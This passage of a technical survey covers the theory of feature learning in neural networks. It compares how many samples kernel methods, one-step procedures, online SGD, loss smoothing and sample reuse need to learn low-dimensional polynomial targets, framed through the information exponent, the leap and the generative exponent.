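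Suppose the degree of the target and the number r of hidden directions are fixed, and the number of samples is n = d^{p+δ} with δ between 0 and 1. Then f̂ captures only the part of the target of degree at most p. If the gradients of this part span the hidden subspace, the span of the top r eigenvectors of the averaged matrix converges to that subspace. The number of samples needed to recover the subspace therefore depends on the smallest p for which the gradients span it, not on the full degree of the target.

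The inputs in this theorem are uniform on the hypercube, where every coordinate is 1 or −1, so x₁²x₂² is constant and there is nothing to learn. To exclude such cases, the theorem limits the subspace's coherence, which is d/r times the largest squared length of a coordinate unit vector after projection onto the subspace. The coherence is 1 for a subspace spread evenly over the coordinates and d/r for one that contains a coordinate axis. It must be smaller than d^{1/2+δ/4} by a factor of a positive power of d. At d = 1000 and δ = 1/2, d^{1/2+δ/4} is about 75, while the plane of x₁ and x₂ has coherence 500.

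For a plane that is spread out, let z₁ and z₂ be the projections of the input, and let the target be z₁²z₂²/3. Its degree-2 part is close to (z₁² + z₂² − 2)/3, which varies in both directions, so p = 2 is enough. With δ = 1/2, on the order of 3.2 × 10⁷ samples suffice, whereas learning the whole target with the same kernel takes 10¹². The first fit still misses 4/9 of the target's mean square. A smaller δ requires fewer samples, but the error bound for the matrix contains the term d^{−δ/2}, which is still 0.7 at δ = 0.1. For h₄(z₁), the method does not reduce the number of samples, because no part below degree 4 can be used to find the direction.

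This method is closely related to the one-step procedure. Under Gaussian inputs, if the part of degree at most 2 has no linear term, its gradient is Hx and the average outer product of the gradient with itself is H². The kernel learned by the one-step network compares two inputs through Hx·Hx′ = xᵀH²x′, so in the ideal limit both methods weight the input directions by the same matrix. A linear part with coefficient vector b adds bbᵀ to the average outer product, which therefore captures both directions of x₁ + h₂(x₂), even though H has rank 1 for this function.

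Recursive feature machines, a kernel method from earlier work, use the estimated matrix to change the kernel. They replace the inner product x·x′ with xᵀMx′, where M is the averaged outer product plus a small multiple η of the identity, rescaled to a fixed trace, then fit again and repeat. Zhu and colleagues prove that the first update stretches every hidden direction, relative to directions outside the hidden subspace, by a factor of at least about √(1 + κ/η), where κ is the smallest eigenvalue of the low-degree part's gradient covariance on the hidden subspace. In the example, κ is 4/9. When δ = 1/2, η is slightly larger than d^{−1/4}, which is 0.18 at d = 1000, so the guaranteed stretch is less than a factor of 2.

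They do not prove that the second fit predicts better, but they conjecture that it behaves as if the input dimension were d√η, which is about 420 here. By their formula, even with that dimension, the second fit could not learn the degree-3 part after one update.

Zhu and colleagues ran simulations with d = 100 and the targets z₁ + h₄(z₁) and z₁z₂ + h₂(z₁)h₂(z₂). As the sample size grew, the first fit found the subspace while its test error was still large. Over five rounds of reweighting, both the error and the angle to the true subspace fell substantially. They also tested hidden directions supported on only four coordinates, which violate the coherence condition, and they interpret their experiments as evidence that the method works in more cases than the theorem covers.

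### A statistical definition

Many papers speak of feature learning whenever the hidden weights or the kernel change during training. Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, require in addition that the change make estimation easier. In their definition, as the number of samples N grows:

1. The trained kernel stays at a distance from the initial kernel that does not vanish.
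2. The trained predictor is a linear function of the learned features.
3. Some linear function of those features approximates the target, with an error that tends to zero.
4. That function lies almost entirely in the span of the kernel's top k eigenfunctions, where k is much smaller than N.
5. The way the output layer is fitted exploits this, so that its error shrinks when little of the function lies outside that span.

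The error should then be of order k/N. The definition excludes a kernel that suited the target from the start, since nothing was learned, and a kernel that changes without becoming better suited to the target. Methods other than neural networks can also meet the definition. For example, the LASSO, a linear regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, does so when it selects the right variables.

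The main application is mean-field Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise of level λ (the temperature), described through the distribution of the neurons. Shang and colleagues train only the hidden weights, which they keep on the unit sphere, and give all neurons the same output weight. The target is a weighted average of M neurons with the same activation as the network.

When λd is small, the distribution training eventually reaches concentrates near the M hidden directions, even though the noise tends to spread it out. If the directions are well separated and λ is of order 1/N or less, the mean square error is of order Md/N up to logarithms. For a single direction this is d/N, whereas standard regression with the initial random features has an error of at least order d^k/N, where k is the information exponent of the activation. In both cases the trained kernel provably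 differs from the initial one by a fixed amount.

These are strong rates, but they say little about training in practice or about polynomials:

- The convergence guarantee requires a time exponential in N.
- The activation, and therefore the target, has to be bounded, which excludes every non-constant polynomial.
- If the target's link function differs from the activation, the method can fail to learn it with any amount of data, and Shang and colleagues give an example.

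The fifth condition also adds little in this application. Shang and colleagues verify it by choosing the trained network itself as the function that represents the target, so the output layer has no error relative to that function. The argument then depends entirely on the third condition, which follows from the error bound they prove separately.

Another weakness of the definition is that it keeps d fixed while N grows, which matters when studying how the required resources grow with dimension. It allows k to be of order d⁴ as well as of order d. Yang's degree selection would therefore seem to qualify whenever L exceeds ℓ₀, because the kernel changes, the target lies in the span of its eigenfunctions, and their number does not depend on N.

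### Weights, kernel, subspace and error

The methods differ in which parts of feature learning they achieve:

| Method | Hidden weights move | Kernel changes | Hidden subspace found | Proven effect on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy training | Slightly | No | No | None |
| One gradient step | Yes | Yes | Yes | d²r + r^p samples instead of d^p |
| Degree selection | No | Yes | No | Faster decrease with n, same power of d |
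| Projected gradient descent | Slightly | Restricted to top eigenvectors | No | Faster decrease with n, same power of d |
| Reweighted kernel | No hidden weights | Yes | Yes | None yet for the second fit |
| Mean-field Langevin dynamics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Md/N, after exponential time |

None of the first three properties guarantees a lower power of d. Weights can move without changing the kernel, a kernel can change without favouring any direction, and a fitted predictor can reveal the subspace and still predict badly. In the one-step procedure, the power falls because the second stage uses a kernel concentrated on the subspace.

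Suppose that d = 1000 and a learner has already fitted one polynomial of degree 4 on a plane and now needs to fit another on the same plane. If it reuses the hidden layer from the one-step procedure, it needs thousands of samples according to the transfer bound. With a kernel adapted only to the degree, it again needs about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ samples.

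## Why single-pass training is slow on some polynomials

For a target such as h₄(u·x), a single gradient step needs about d⁴ samples, as many as a fixed kernel. Many small steps need fewer, because each gain in overlap with the hidden direction makes the next gain easier. Progress can still be very slow at first, when the overlap is only about 1/√d.

### The information exponent

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out how slow. In the case that matters here, a single neuron g(w·x) learns from labels g(u·x) plus noise. The link function g is known, and w and u have length 1. With Gaussian inputs, the expected squared loss depends on w only through the overlap ρ = w·u. Apart from the noise, it equals

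2 Σⱼ αⱼ²(1 − ρʲ),

where the αⱼ are the Hermite coefficients of g. Near ρ = 0, the lowest power of ρ dominates. The information exponent k is the degree of that power, so it is the lowest j ≥ 1 with αⱼ ≠ 0. At d = 1000, a typical random start has ρ = 0.03, and the loss has the following slopes there:

| Link function | Expected loss | k | Size of the slope at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (h₁ + h₃)/√2 | 2 − ρ − ρ³ | 1 | 1.0 |
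| h₂ | 2 − 2ρ² | 2 | 0.13 |
| h₃ | 2 − 2ρ³ | 3 | 0.006 |

Mixing a linear term into h₃ makes the initial slope more than 150 times steeper. Similarly, subtracting 3z from z³ raises its information exponent from 1 to 3.

If the neuron's activation s differs from g, the product of their degree-j coefficients replaces αⱼ². Only degrees present in both functions then help, so a neuron with activation z learns nothing from the target h₂. The signs of these products also matter. If the products at degrees 2 and 4 are equal in size, but positive at degree 2 and negative at degree 4, the overlap rises to about 0.71 and stays there. A wide network has output weights of both signs, so some neurons start with the right sign.

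### From the slope to the number of samples

At each step, online SGD moves w by η times the negative gradient on one new example and rescales w to length 1. This affects the overlap in three ways, ignoring constants:

- **Drift.** On average, the step raises ρ by ηρ^{k−1}.
- **Noise.** The gradient also has a random component of order 1 along u. Over T steps, these components add up to about η√T.
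- **Rescaling.** The gradient has length √d and is perpendicular to w. Each step therefore lengthens w by a factor of about 1 + η²d/2, and the rescaling shrinks ρ by the same factor.

With drift alone, growing from 1/√d to a constant takes

- about 1/η steps for k = 1, since ρ grows at a constant rate
- about (log d)/η steps for k = 2, since ρ grows exponentially
- about d^{(k−2)/2}/η steps for k ≥ 3, since ρ grows very slowly at first and then accelerates.

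A larger η would shorten all these times, but the accumulated noise must not exceed the initial overlap, so η√T can be at most about 1/√d. For k ≥ 3, substituting T = d^{(k−2)/2}/η gives η ≤ d^{−k/2} and therefore

T ≥ d^{k−1}.

Rescaling imposes the same limit on η, because the drift must outweigh the shrinkage at the start of training. With k = 3 and d = 1000, the step size is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ and training takes about a million samples. The same calculation gives d samples for k = 1 and d log² d for k = 2.

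Ben Arous and colleagues prove that these rates are right up to logarithmic factors:

| k | Overlap tends to 1 if n is far above | No weak recovery if n is far below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | d |
| 2 | d log² d | d log d |
| 3 or more | d^{k−1} log² d | d^{k−1} |

The positive results assume a suitable step size, a positive initial overlap, and an expected loss that falls steadily as ρ goes from 0 to 1. For odd k, a negative initial overlap drifts towards zero. The negative result for k ≥ 3 assumes that the step size η is at most of order 1/√(nd). For step sizes up to order 1/d, the same argument rules out success only with fewer than about d^{k/2} samples.

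SGD uses most of its samples in the early search, when the overlap ρ is small. With the best step size at every stage, doubling the overlap takes about d/ρ^{2k−4} samples. For k = 3 and d = 1000, that is about a million samples at ρ = 0.03, 100,000 at ρ = 0.1, and 4,000 at ρ = 0.5. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that for every k ≥ 2, the share of samples used after weak recovery tends to zero as d grows. In simulations with d = 3000, they gave SGD 90 million samples to learn z³ − 3z from a random start. Nearly all the samples it needed were used to reach a substantial overlap. When the initial overlap was 0.5, 1.5 million samples were more than enough.

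### A lower bound based on correlations

The rate d^{k−1} applies to one algorithm, so theorists use the correlational statistical query (CSQ) model to bound many gradient methods at once. A learner in this model chooses functions h(x) and receives only the average of y·h(x) for each, with an error of up to τ. Gradient descent on the squared loss fits this model if its gradients are averaged over the whole input distribution, because labels enter the gradient only through products of this form.

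Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, prove that a CSQ learner with q queries can reliably reach a loss below 1/2 only if τ is at most about

(log(qd)/d)^{k/4}.

The power k/4 comes from how similar the possible targets are. Two random directions overlap by about 1/√d, so the corresponding targets have correlation about d^{−k/2}. Suppose a query function h of mean square 1 has correlation at least τ with each of N such targets. Then its correlation with their sum is at least Nτ. The sum has mean square about N + N²d^{−k/2}, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality τ² is at most about 1/N + d^{−k/2}. If τ is well above d^{−k/4}, each query can therefore test only about 1/τ² directions. A high-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, so polynomially many queries cannot test them all.

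An average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n. Setting τ equal to this error turns the bound into n ≥ d^{k/2}, up to logarithms. This last step is only a heuristic, because sampling errors are random while the theorem allows the worst possible errors. Damian and colleagues gave the same caveat for a similar bound in their 2022 paper on the one-step procedure.

For the link function h_k at d = 1000, the rates without constants and logarithms are:

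| k | Fixed kernel, d^k | Online SGD, d^{k−1} | CSQ bound, d^{k/2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁴ |
| 4 | 10¹² | 10⁹ | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹² | 3 × 10⁷ |

### Smoothing the loss

The 2023 paper also closes the gap between the last two columns by replacing the loss at w with the average loss over the points (w + λz)/|w + λz|, where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. These points can lie far from w, because λ can be as large as d^{1/4}, which is 5.6 at d = 1000.

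For k = 3, the informative part of the loss is proportional to ρ³. When λ is large, the overlap of a shifted point with u is about (ρ + λz·u)/λ. Since z·u has mean 0 and mean square of about 1/d, the average cube is about

(ρ³ + 3ρλ²/d)/λ³.

Smoothing creates a term that is linear in ρ, with slope 3/(λd). At a random start, this slope is smaller than the original slope, 3ρ² = 3/d, by a factor of λ. But the noise falls by a factor of λ³. The gradient on one example now averages over many nearly unrelated directions, which largely cancel, so its typical length drops from √d to √d/λ³. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of λ², which is 32 at d = 1000.

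This advantage lasts until ρ reaches about λ/√d, or 0.18. From there, the formula d/ρ² for ordinary SGD gives about 32,000 further samples, and the smoothed phase before it needs about the same number. For general k ≥ 3, the total is about

d^{k−1}/λ^{2k−4} + d/ε

samples for a loss of ε. With λ = d^{1/4}, the first term becomes d^{k/2}, which matches the CSQ bound. The second term comes from a final phase without smoothing. Damian, Nichani and colleagues tested a version with small batches for k = 3, 4 and 5, in dimensions from 256 to 8,192. The number of samples needed to reach a squared overlap of 0.5 grew roughly like d^{k/2}, as predicted. Both the theorem and the experiments concern a single neuron that uses the correct link function.

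The smoothing paper conjectures that ordinary minibatch SGD, which averages the gradient over a small batch, can achieve the same with a well-chosen batch size and learning rate. The noise in SGD keeps moving the weights, which may have a similar effect to averaging the loss over nearby points. A calculation in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging. At a random start, the gradient from a fresh batch of n examples has a squared overlap with u of about n/d^k. This exceeds the squared overlap of a random vector, 1/d, only if n exceeds d^{k−1}. However, the calculation covers only one step, and the conjecture depends on noise acting over many steps. Training that reuses samples is not bound by these limits, and for polynomials of one hidden direction it can succeed with nearly d samples.

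### Climbing a staircase

When a target has several hidden directions, finding one can make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, study this effect with inputs whose coordinates are independently 1 or −1, and with targets that depend on a few unknown coordinates. Compare

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃.

Both polynomials have degree 3 and depend on the same three coordinates. Any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ samples to learn either one.

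Consider a neuron whose weights are still small. Apart from a factor for its output weight, wᵢ grows at a rate equal to the average of y·xᵢ·s′(w·x), where s′ is the derivative of the activation. Expanding s′ in powers of w·x shows which weights drive the growth of others. For the first target, to leading order and ignoring constants,

- w₁ grows at a constant rate, because of the term x₁
- w₂ grows at a rate proportional to w₁, because of x₁x₂
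- w₃ grows at a rate proportional to w₁w₂, because of x₁x₂x₃.

Once w₁ is large, w₂ grows quickly, and then w₃ does too. About d samples are enough for all three. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, w₁ grows at a rate proportional to w₂w₃, which is only about 1/d at the start, and the other two weights start just as slowly. The three must grow together, as ρ does for h₃, and this takes about d² samples. At d = 1000, the two extra terms in the first target reduce the number of samples needed from about a million to about a thousand.

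A target has the merged-staircase property if one can order its monomials so that each adds at most one new variable. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has this property, since the last monomial adds no new variables. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃x₄ adds two new variables in any order.

Abbe and colleagues prove that a two-layer network trained in the mean-field regime on fresh batches can learn a target from a number of samples proportional to d only if the target has this property. In the limit of large d, the weights on the relevant coordinates start at exactly zero. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, w₂ can then grow only if w₃ is nonzero, and vice versa, so both stay at zero.

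The property is also sufficient for almost every choice of the monomials' coefficients. The exceptions have symmetries. For example, swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ unchanged, so in the limit every neuron keeps w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄, and the network cannot distinguish x₁x₃ from x₂x₃. The proof of sufficiency trains the two layers one after the other and uses the activation (1 + t)^L, where L = 2^{8P} for P relevant coordinates. For P = 3, L is about 17 million. For simple staircases such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the proof works with any sufficiently smooth activation whose derivatives at zero, up to order P, are nonzero.

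### The leap

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend the idea to targets that skip some steps of the staircase. They write the target as a sum of products of Hermite polynomials and put the terms in order. Each term then has a total degree in the variables that no earlier term contains. The largest of these degrees depends on the order, and the leap L is its smallest possible value. When the target depends on a single direction, L equals the information exponent. For inputs of ±1, monomials replace the Hermite products, and a leap of 1 is the merged-staircase property.

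The 2023 paper conjectures that online SGD needs about d^{L−1} samples, or about d if L = 1, up to logarithms. With Gaussian inputs and d = 1000, this gives:

| Target | New degrees, term by term | Leap | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 10³ |
| x₁²x₂² | 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 10³ |
| x₁²x₂ | 1, 2 | 2 | 10³ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | 10⁶ |
| h₂(x₁) + h₄(x₂) | 2, 4 | 4 | 10⁹ |

The second row is the standard example, and the one-step theorem requires about d² samples for it. The target x₁²x₂, on which the one-step procedure fails, also has a leap of only 2. Training finds the second axis from the linear part, x₂, and then the first axis from the remaining term.

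Under Gaussian inputs, the leap can depend on the choice of coordinates. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has leap 1 in the coordinates x₁ and x₂. With u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and u₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, it becomes √2u₁ + (u₁² − u₂²)/2. This has leap 2 because u₂ appears only squared. Since a network with randomly oriented weights has no preferred coordinates, the relevant leap is the largest one over all rotations of the hidden subspace. In this example, having leap 2 instead of 1 should increase training time by only a logarithmic factor.

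Abbe and colleagues also prove CSQ bounds for several directions, showing that the required computation grows at least like d^L for inputs of ±1 and d^{L/2} for Gaussian inputs. For L ≥ 2, the bound for ±1 inputs matches the total computation of online SGD, which takes d^{L−1} steps of about d operations per neuron.

### Plateaus and sudden drops

Missing steps in the staircase show up as plateaus in the loss. While the weights for the next group of variables are still of size 1/√d, they contribute almost nothing to the output, and the loss hardly changes. When they reach a constant size, the network can fit the new term, and the loss drops, then stays flat until the weights for the following group have grown. On each plateau the network is close to a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. The 2023 paper calls this pattern saddle-to-saddle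 dynamics.

In one simulation, a two-layer network with 300 neurons learned

x₁ + x₁x₂⋯x₅ + x₁x₂⋯x₉ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₄

from inputs of ±1 with d = 100. The four terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new variables. Both layers trained together with a constant step size. The loss fell in four stages, after periods of roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. In another experiment, with a five-layer network and d between 50 and 400, the plateaus became more pronounced as d grew.

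Training can therefore still be making progress when the loss is flat. Even after a network finds the right variables, it may fit the polynomial slowly. In runs on x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with Gaussian inputs in d = 50 dimensions, the weights soon lined up with the three coordinates, but a two-layer network struggled to fit the terms. A five-layer network found a better fit faster.

Intermediate terms can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. For the product x₁x₂⋯x₆ at d = 1000, the conjectured rate gives 10¹⁵ samples. Adding x₁x₂x₃ to the target reduces this to 10⁶, and adding every intermediate product from x₁ to x₁x₂⋯x₅ reduces it to 10³.

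### What is proved for which algorithm

The rates for several directions have different standing depending on how the network trains:

| Statement | Training | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About d samples suffice for merged staircases, apart from exceptional coefficients, and for no other targets | Two layers, mean-field regime, fresh batches, inputs of ±1 | Proved |
| The hidden layer finds the relevant coordinates in about d^{L−1} steps | Two layers, layer-wise online SGD with projections, Gaussian inputs, L ≥ 2 | Proved for nested products |
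| The test error also becomes small | The same | Proved for h_L(x₁), x₁x₂⋯x_L and sums of nested products of distinct variables |
| About d^{L−1} steps, or d if L = 1, are necessary and sufficient | Standard online SGD on fully connected networks | Conjectured, apart from exceptional coefficients |

Nested products are sums such as h₂(x₁) + h₂(x₁)h₃(x₂), where each term contains all the factors of the previous one. The standard example x₁²x₂² is not of this form, so its entry of 10³ samples relies on the conjecture. Zhang and colleagues later proved a rate of nearly d for such targets, but with a different layer-wise procedure.

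The projections keep the hidden weights from growing too large. In layer-wise training, the output layer does not fit the target while the hidden layer is learning, so nothing else stops the hidden weights from growing after they align with the right coordinates. Because the projections act on individual coordinates, the theorem requires the hidden directions to lie along coordinate axes. It also assumes that the output weights start out tiny, so that the neurons hardly affect one another.

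The length of each plateau is less certain than the total time. Under the theorem, which uses a constant step size, learning a term that adds D new degrees takes about d^{(D+L)/2−1} steps, which is longer than d^{D−1} whenever D is below the leap L. Abbe and colleagues obtain d^{D−1} by changing the step size between plateaus, and only when the number of new degrees rises from one term to the next. They also see the shorter times in simulations with a constant step size, but do not know why.

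### Are high exponents artificial?

Exponents of 3 or more are arguably rare. A link function has exponent 1 unless its linear Hermite coefficient is exactly zero, so a polynomial with randomly chosen coefficients has exponent 1 with probability 1. ReLU and the sigmoid also have exponent 1. Even functions such as z² and |z| have no linear part, but their exponent is usually 2, which adds only a logarithmic factor. For a single direction, an exponent of 3 requires a coincidence, such as the −3 in z³ − 3z, which exactly cancels the linear Hermite component of z³.

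Almost every polynomial of degree 2 or more in a fixed number of directions also has leap 1, because the linear part reveals one direction and the degree-2 part links it to the others.

But a small linear part may help little at realistic dimensions. The function z³ − 2.9z equals √6h₃(z) + 0.1h₁(z), so it has exponent 1. At a random start with d = 1000, its linear part contributes 0.01 to the slope of the correlation, less than the 0.018 from the cubic part. Averaging yx over the sample, which uses only the linear part, needs about 600,000 samples to reach a squared overlap of one half, not much better than the roughly one million for exponent 3. The exponent describes behavior as d grows with the target fixed, and a target with a small linear part can behave as if it had none until d is very large.

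A training procedure can also raise the exponent by removing the low-degree part of the labels. Damian and colleagues, for example, subtract the linear part, which turns z³ into z³ − 3z. With the same labels, online SGD at d = 1000 would need about a million samples instead of about a thousand. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* that centring or a linear fit can also remove the linear term of the early gradient in deep networks, which leaves the second-order term to reveal several directions.

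Ordinary training has a similar effect. Once the network has fitted the linear part, it has to find any further directions from the remaining errors, which no longer contain that part. For x₁ + h₃(x₂), it finds the first axis from about d samples but needs about d² for the second.

Symmetry can also produce a large leap without a numerical coincidence. The product x₁x₂x₃ changes sign whenever one of its variables does. Any function with this property contains only terms that are odd in all three variables, so it has no term of degree 1 or 2, whatever its coefficients. Other symmetries can further multiply the number of samples needed. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (Waber, Piccolo and colleagues, 2026) studies targets with many directions that are shifted copies of one another, and finds that online SGD needs more than d^{k−1} samples if training ignores the symmetry.

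## Reused samples and the generative exponent

The rates in the last section are limits on training that uses each example once. Ben Arous and colleagues proved their lower bounds for SGD that takes small steps and keeps the weights at length 1. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) extends the result to standard SGD, which needs at least about d^{k−1} steps for a bounded link function with information exponent k ≥ 2. In practice, people train on the same examples many times, and even a second step on the same example can make learning faster than these limits allow.

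### Two steps on one example

Take a neuron s(w·x) whose output is still small compared with the label y. Apart from a constant factor, its negative gradient on the squared loss is y s′(w·x) x. A first step of size η changes w to w + ηy s′(w·x) x. On the same example, the second step then moves w along

y s′(w·x + η|x|² y s′(w·x)) x.

The label now also appears inside s′, because the first step moved w along x itself. Since |x|² is about d, a step size of η = c/d shifts the neuron's input by about c·y·s′(w·x), which does not shrink as d grows. Writing p for w·x and expanding in powers of c gives

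[y s′(p) + c y² s′(p)s″(p) + (c²/2) y³ s′(p)²s‴(p) + …] x.

On a fresh example x′, the first step would shift the neuron's input by ηy s′(w·x)(x·x′). The inner product of two independent inputs is about √d, so at d = 1000 this shift is about 30 times smaller than the shift on x itself. It also does not depend on the label of x′.

The second gradient therefore contains y², y³ and higher powers of the label, even with the squared loss. The CSQ bounds cover only averages of y times a function of x, so they do not apply.

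Let y = h₃(z) with z = u·x. This label has no correlation with z or with h₂(z). Its powers do, as the even moments of a Gaussian (1, 3, 15, 105 and 945) show:

- E[y²h₂(z)] = 36/(6√2), or about 4.24
- E[y³z] = 324/(6√6), or about 22.0

So y² has information exponent 2 and y³ has 1. Ignoring constants, at overlap ρ the y term pulls the neuron towards u with strength ρ², the y² term with strength cρ, and the y³ term with strength c². At a random start in 1000 dimensions with c = 0.3, these strengths are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.09.

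The powers of y that appear depend on the activation. If it is quadratic, s‴ is zero and the term in y³ never appears. But squaring the label already helps a lot. For any Hermite polynomial hⱼ with j ≥ 1, E[hⱼ(z)²h₂(z)] equals j√2, so the squared label always has exponent 2.

### The generative exponent

In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) go beyond powers of the label and allow any function T for which T(y) has a finite mean square. They define the generative exponent, written k*, as the smallest information exponent that T(y) can have. It is at most k, since T may leave the label unchanged. Equivalently, k* is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which the conditional average E[hⱼ(z) | y] is nonzero with positive probability over y. Choosing T(y) to be this average at j = k* attains the minimum.

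For a non-constant polynomial, k* is at most 2. A very large label can only come from a large |z|, so z² − 1 is positive on average among the examples with the largest labels. A function T that equals 1 on those labels and 0 elsewhere therefore correlates with h₂(z). If the polynomial is even, z and −z give the same label, so no function of the label correlates with z and k* is exactly 2. For every other non-constant polynomial, k* is 1.

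The function z² exp(−z²) has generative exponent 4. It is even, which rules out degrees 1 and 3. Each label below the maximum can come from two values of z², one below 1 and one above, and their probabilities given the label are inversely proportional to their distances from 1. The average of z² − 1 given the label is therefore always zero, which rules out degree 2. Damian and colleagues also construct smooth link functions with any generative exponent.

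Transforming the labels can reveal signal even in a target that has no correlational signal of any degree. If y = zξ, where ξ is independent standard Gaussian noise, the average label is zero for every input, so the information exponent is infinite. But y² averages to z², so k* is 2.

### Two steps on one batch

In training, the powers of y come from an average over a batch, and the weights after the first step depend on every example in it. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that the mechanism still works despite this dependence. They train the hidden weights by gradient descent on one fixed batch of αd examples, for any constant α > 0, and leave the output weights at their random values. If some polynomial of the label correlates with u·x, then with a suitable step size and weight decay the hidden weights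 reach a constant overlap with u after two steps.

For h₃, the first step leaves the overlap near zero but shifts the neuron's input on each training example by an amount that depends on the label. Dandi and colleagues call this hidden progress. The second step turns that dependence on the label into overlap.

If the link function is even, gradient descent cannot achieve weak recovery in a fixed number of steps with a number of examples proportional to d. In simulations with d = 5000, 15,000 examples and a single ReLU neuron, gradient descent on a reused batch gained a clear overlap with the direction of h₃ at the second step, while training on fresh batches gained none. Neither method learned h₄, which is even. If the number of steps increases with log d, the overlap for h₄ can still grow exponentially, because the pull towards u is proportional to ρ when k* = 2.

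The theorem refuted a 2023 conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing data could at best reach the CSQ rate, about d^{L/2} for leap L. Dandi and colleagues also note that real datasets contain many similar examples, so a single pass over them may already act like reuse. If so, the theory of single-pass training on independent inputs overestimates how hard learning is in practice.

### Nearly d samples for any polynomial of one direction

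It remained open whether even polynomials can be learned this way and whether the trained network predicts well. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) answered both questions in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*. They proved that a two-layer network trained on the squared loss learns any polynomial single-index target of fixed degree to vanishing test error, using d samples times a power of log d and about as many steps. The concurrent paper *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) proves weak recovery from repeated data, using a version of the generative exponent that allows only polynomial functions of the label.

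Earlier algorithms that reached nearly d samples applied a threshold to the labels. Gradient steps on the squared loss produce powers of the labels instead, so Lee and colleagues had to show that powers are enough. For each degree q, there is a number C_q such that, for every polynomial of degree q, some power y^I with I ≤ C_q has information exponent at most 2. If the polynomial is not even, some power has information exponent 1.

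Their algorithm differs from plain SGD in several ways:

- It uses each example for two consecutive steps on the hidden weights, then draws a new one.
- It projects each gradient so that it is perpendicular to the current weight vector, and rescales the weights to length 1.
- After each pair of steps, it moves the weights only a small part of the way to their new position.
- Each neuron has its own polynomial activation, whose Hermite coefficients have random signs and whose degree is at least C_q.
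- The output weights start very small and train only after the hidden layer has finished.

The partial move is there because rescaling shrinks the overlap. With η = c/d, this shrinkage is of order c², while the useful pull from y^I contains a factor c^I. If I is greater than 2, reducing c therefore weakens the pull faster than it reduces the shrinkage. Moving only a fraction τ of the way multiplies the pull by τ and the shrinkage by τ², so the pull is larger than the shrinkage when τ is small enough.

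The overlap then reaches at least 1 over a power of log d. This takes about d steps when k* is 1 and about d log d when k* is 2, much as for online SGD with information exponents 1 and 2. Raising the overlap to 1 − ε takes about d/ε² further steps. For a test error of ε, the total number of samples is about

C(q) · max(d/ε², 1/ε⁸),

up to powers of log d, with a width of order C(q)/ε. The rate is nearly linear in d only for fixed degree and accuracy. C(q) grows exponentially with the degree, partly because only a fraction of the neurons, exponentially small in q, have coefficients with the right signs. The bound on I comes from a compactness argument, which shows that C_q exists but gives no formula for it. The accuracy matters too. At d = 1000 and ε = 0.1, the two terms inside the maximum are 100,000 and 100 million, so the bound for fitting the output layer outweighs the search for the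 direction.

The experiment in the paper is much closer to ordinary training than the algorithm in the theorem is. Lee and colleagues trained 1,024 ReLU neurons on h₃, with step size 1/d and 16,384 gradient steps on the same batch. The test error became small with a number of samples roughly proportional to d. Online SGD did not achieve even weak recovery when the number of samples was on the order of d². The theorem's algorithm reuses an example only once, so the theorem does not explain why thousands of repetitions work.

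For non-polynomial link functions, the same approach needs about d^{k*−1} samples when the generative exponent k* is at least 3. This is the online SGD rate with the information exponent replaced by the generative exponent. The activation has to suit the target's exponents and the power I.

### The step size decides which exponent applies

Repeating an example helps only if the first step is large enough. In the expansion above for h₃, the pull from the new terms exceeds the original ρ² only when c is larger than ρ, and ρ is about 0.03 at d = 1000. The step size at that threshold is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, the same value that online SGD requires for exponent 3. Repeating each example at that step size would therefore gain little, but a step of order 1/d, about 30 times larger, changes the rate.

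Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, analyze this for a broad class of algorithms. With two steps per batch, the number of samples needed rises from d^{k*−1} to d^{k−1} (or d, if the exponent is 1) as the step sizes decrease. The size of the first step on each batch determines where the transitions occur.

Tsiolis and colleagues also obtain y² another way. On each example, they first take a gradient step on the output weight, which adds a multiple of y·s(w·x) to it. The gradient for the hidden weights contains the output weight as a factor, so the next step contains y². Each layer uses each example once. If y² has information exponent 1 or 2 and the output layer's step size is large, nearly d samples are enough. Under further assumptions, a sparsely connected network with D layers does the same with y^D.

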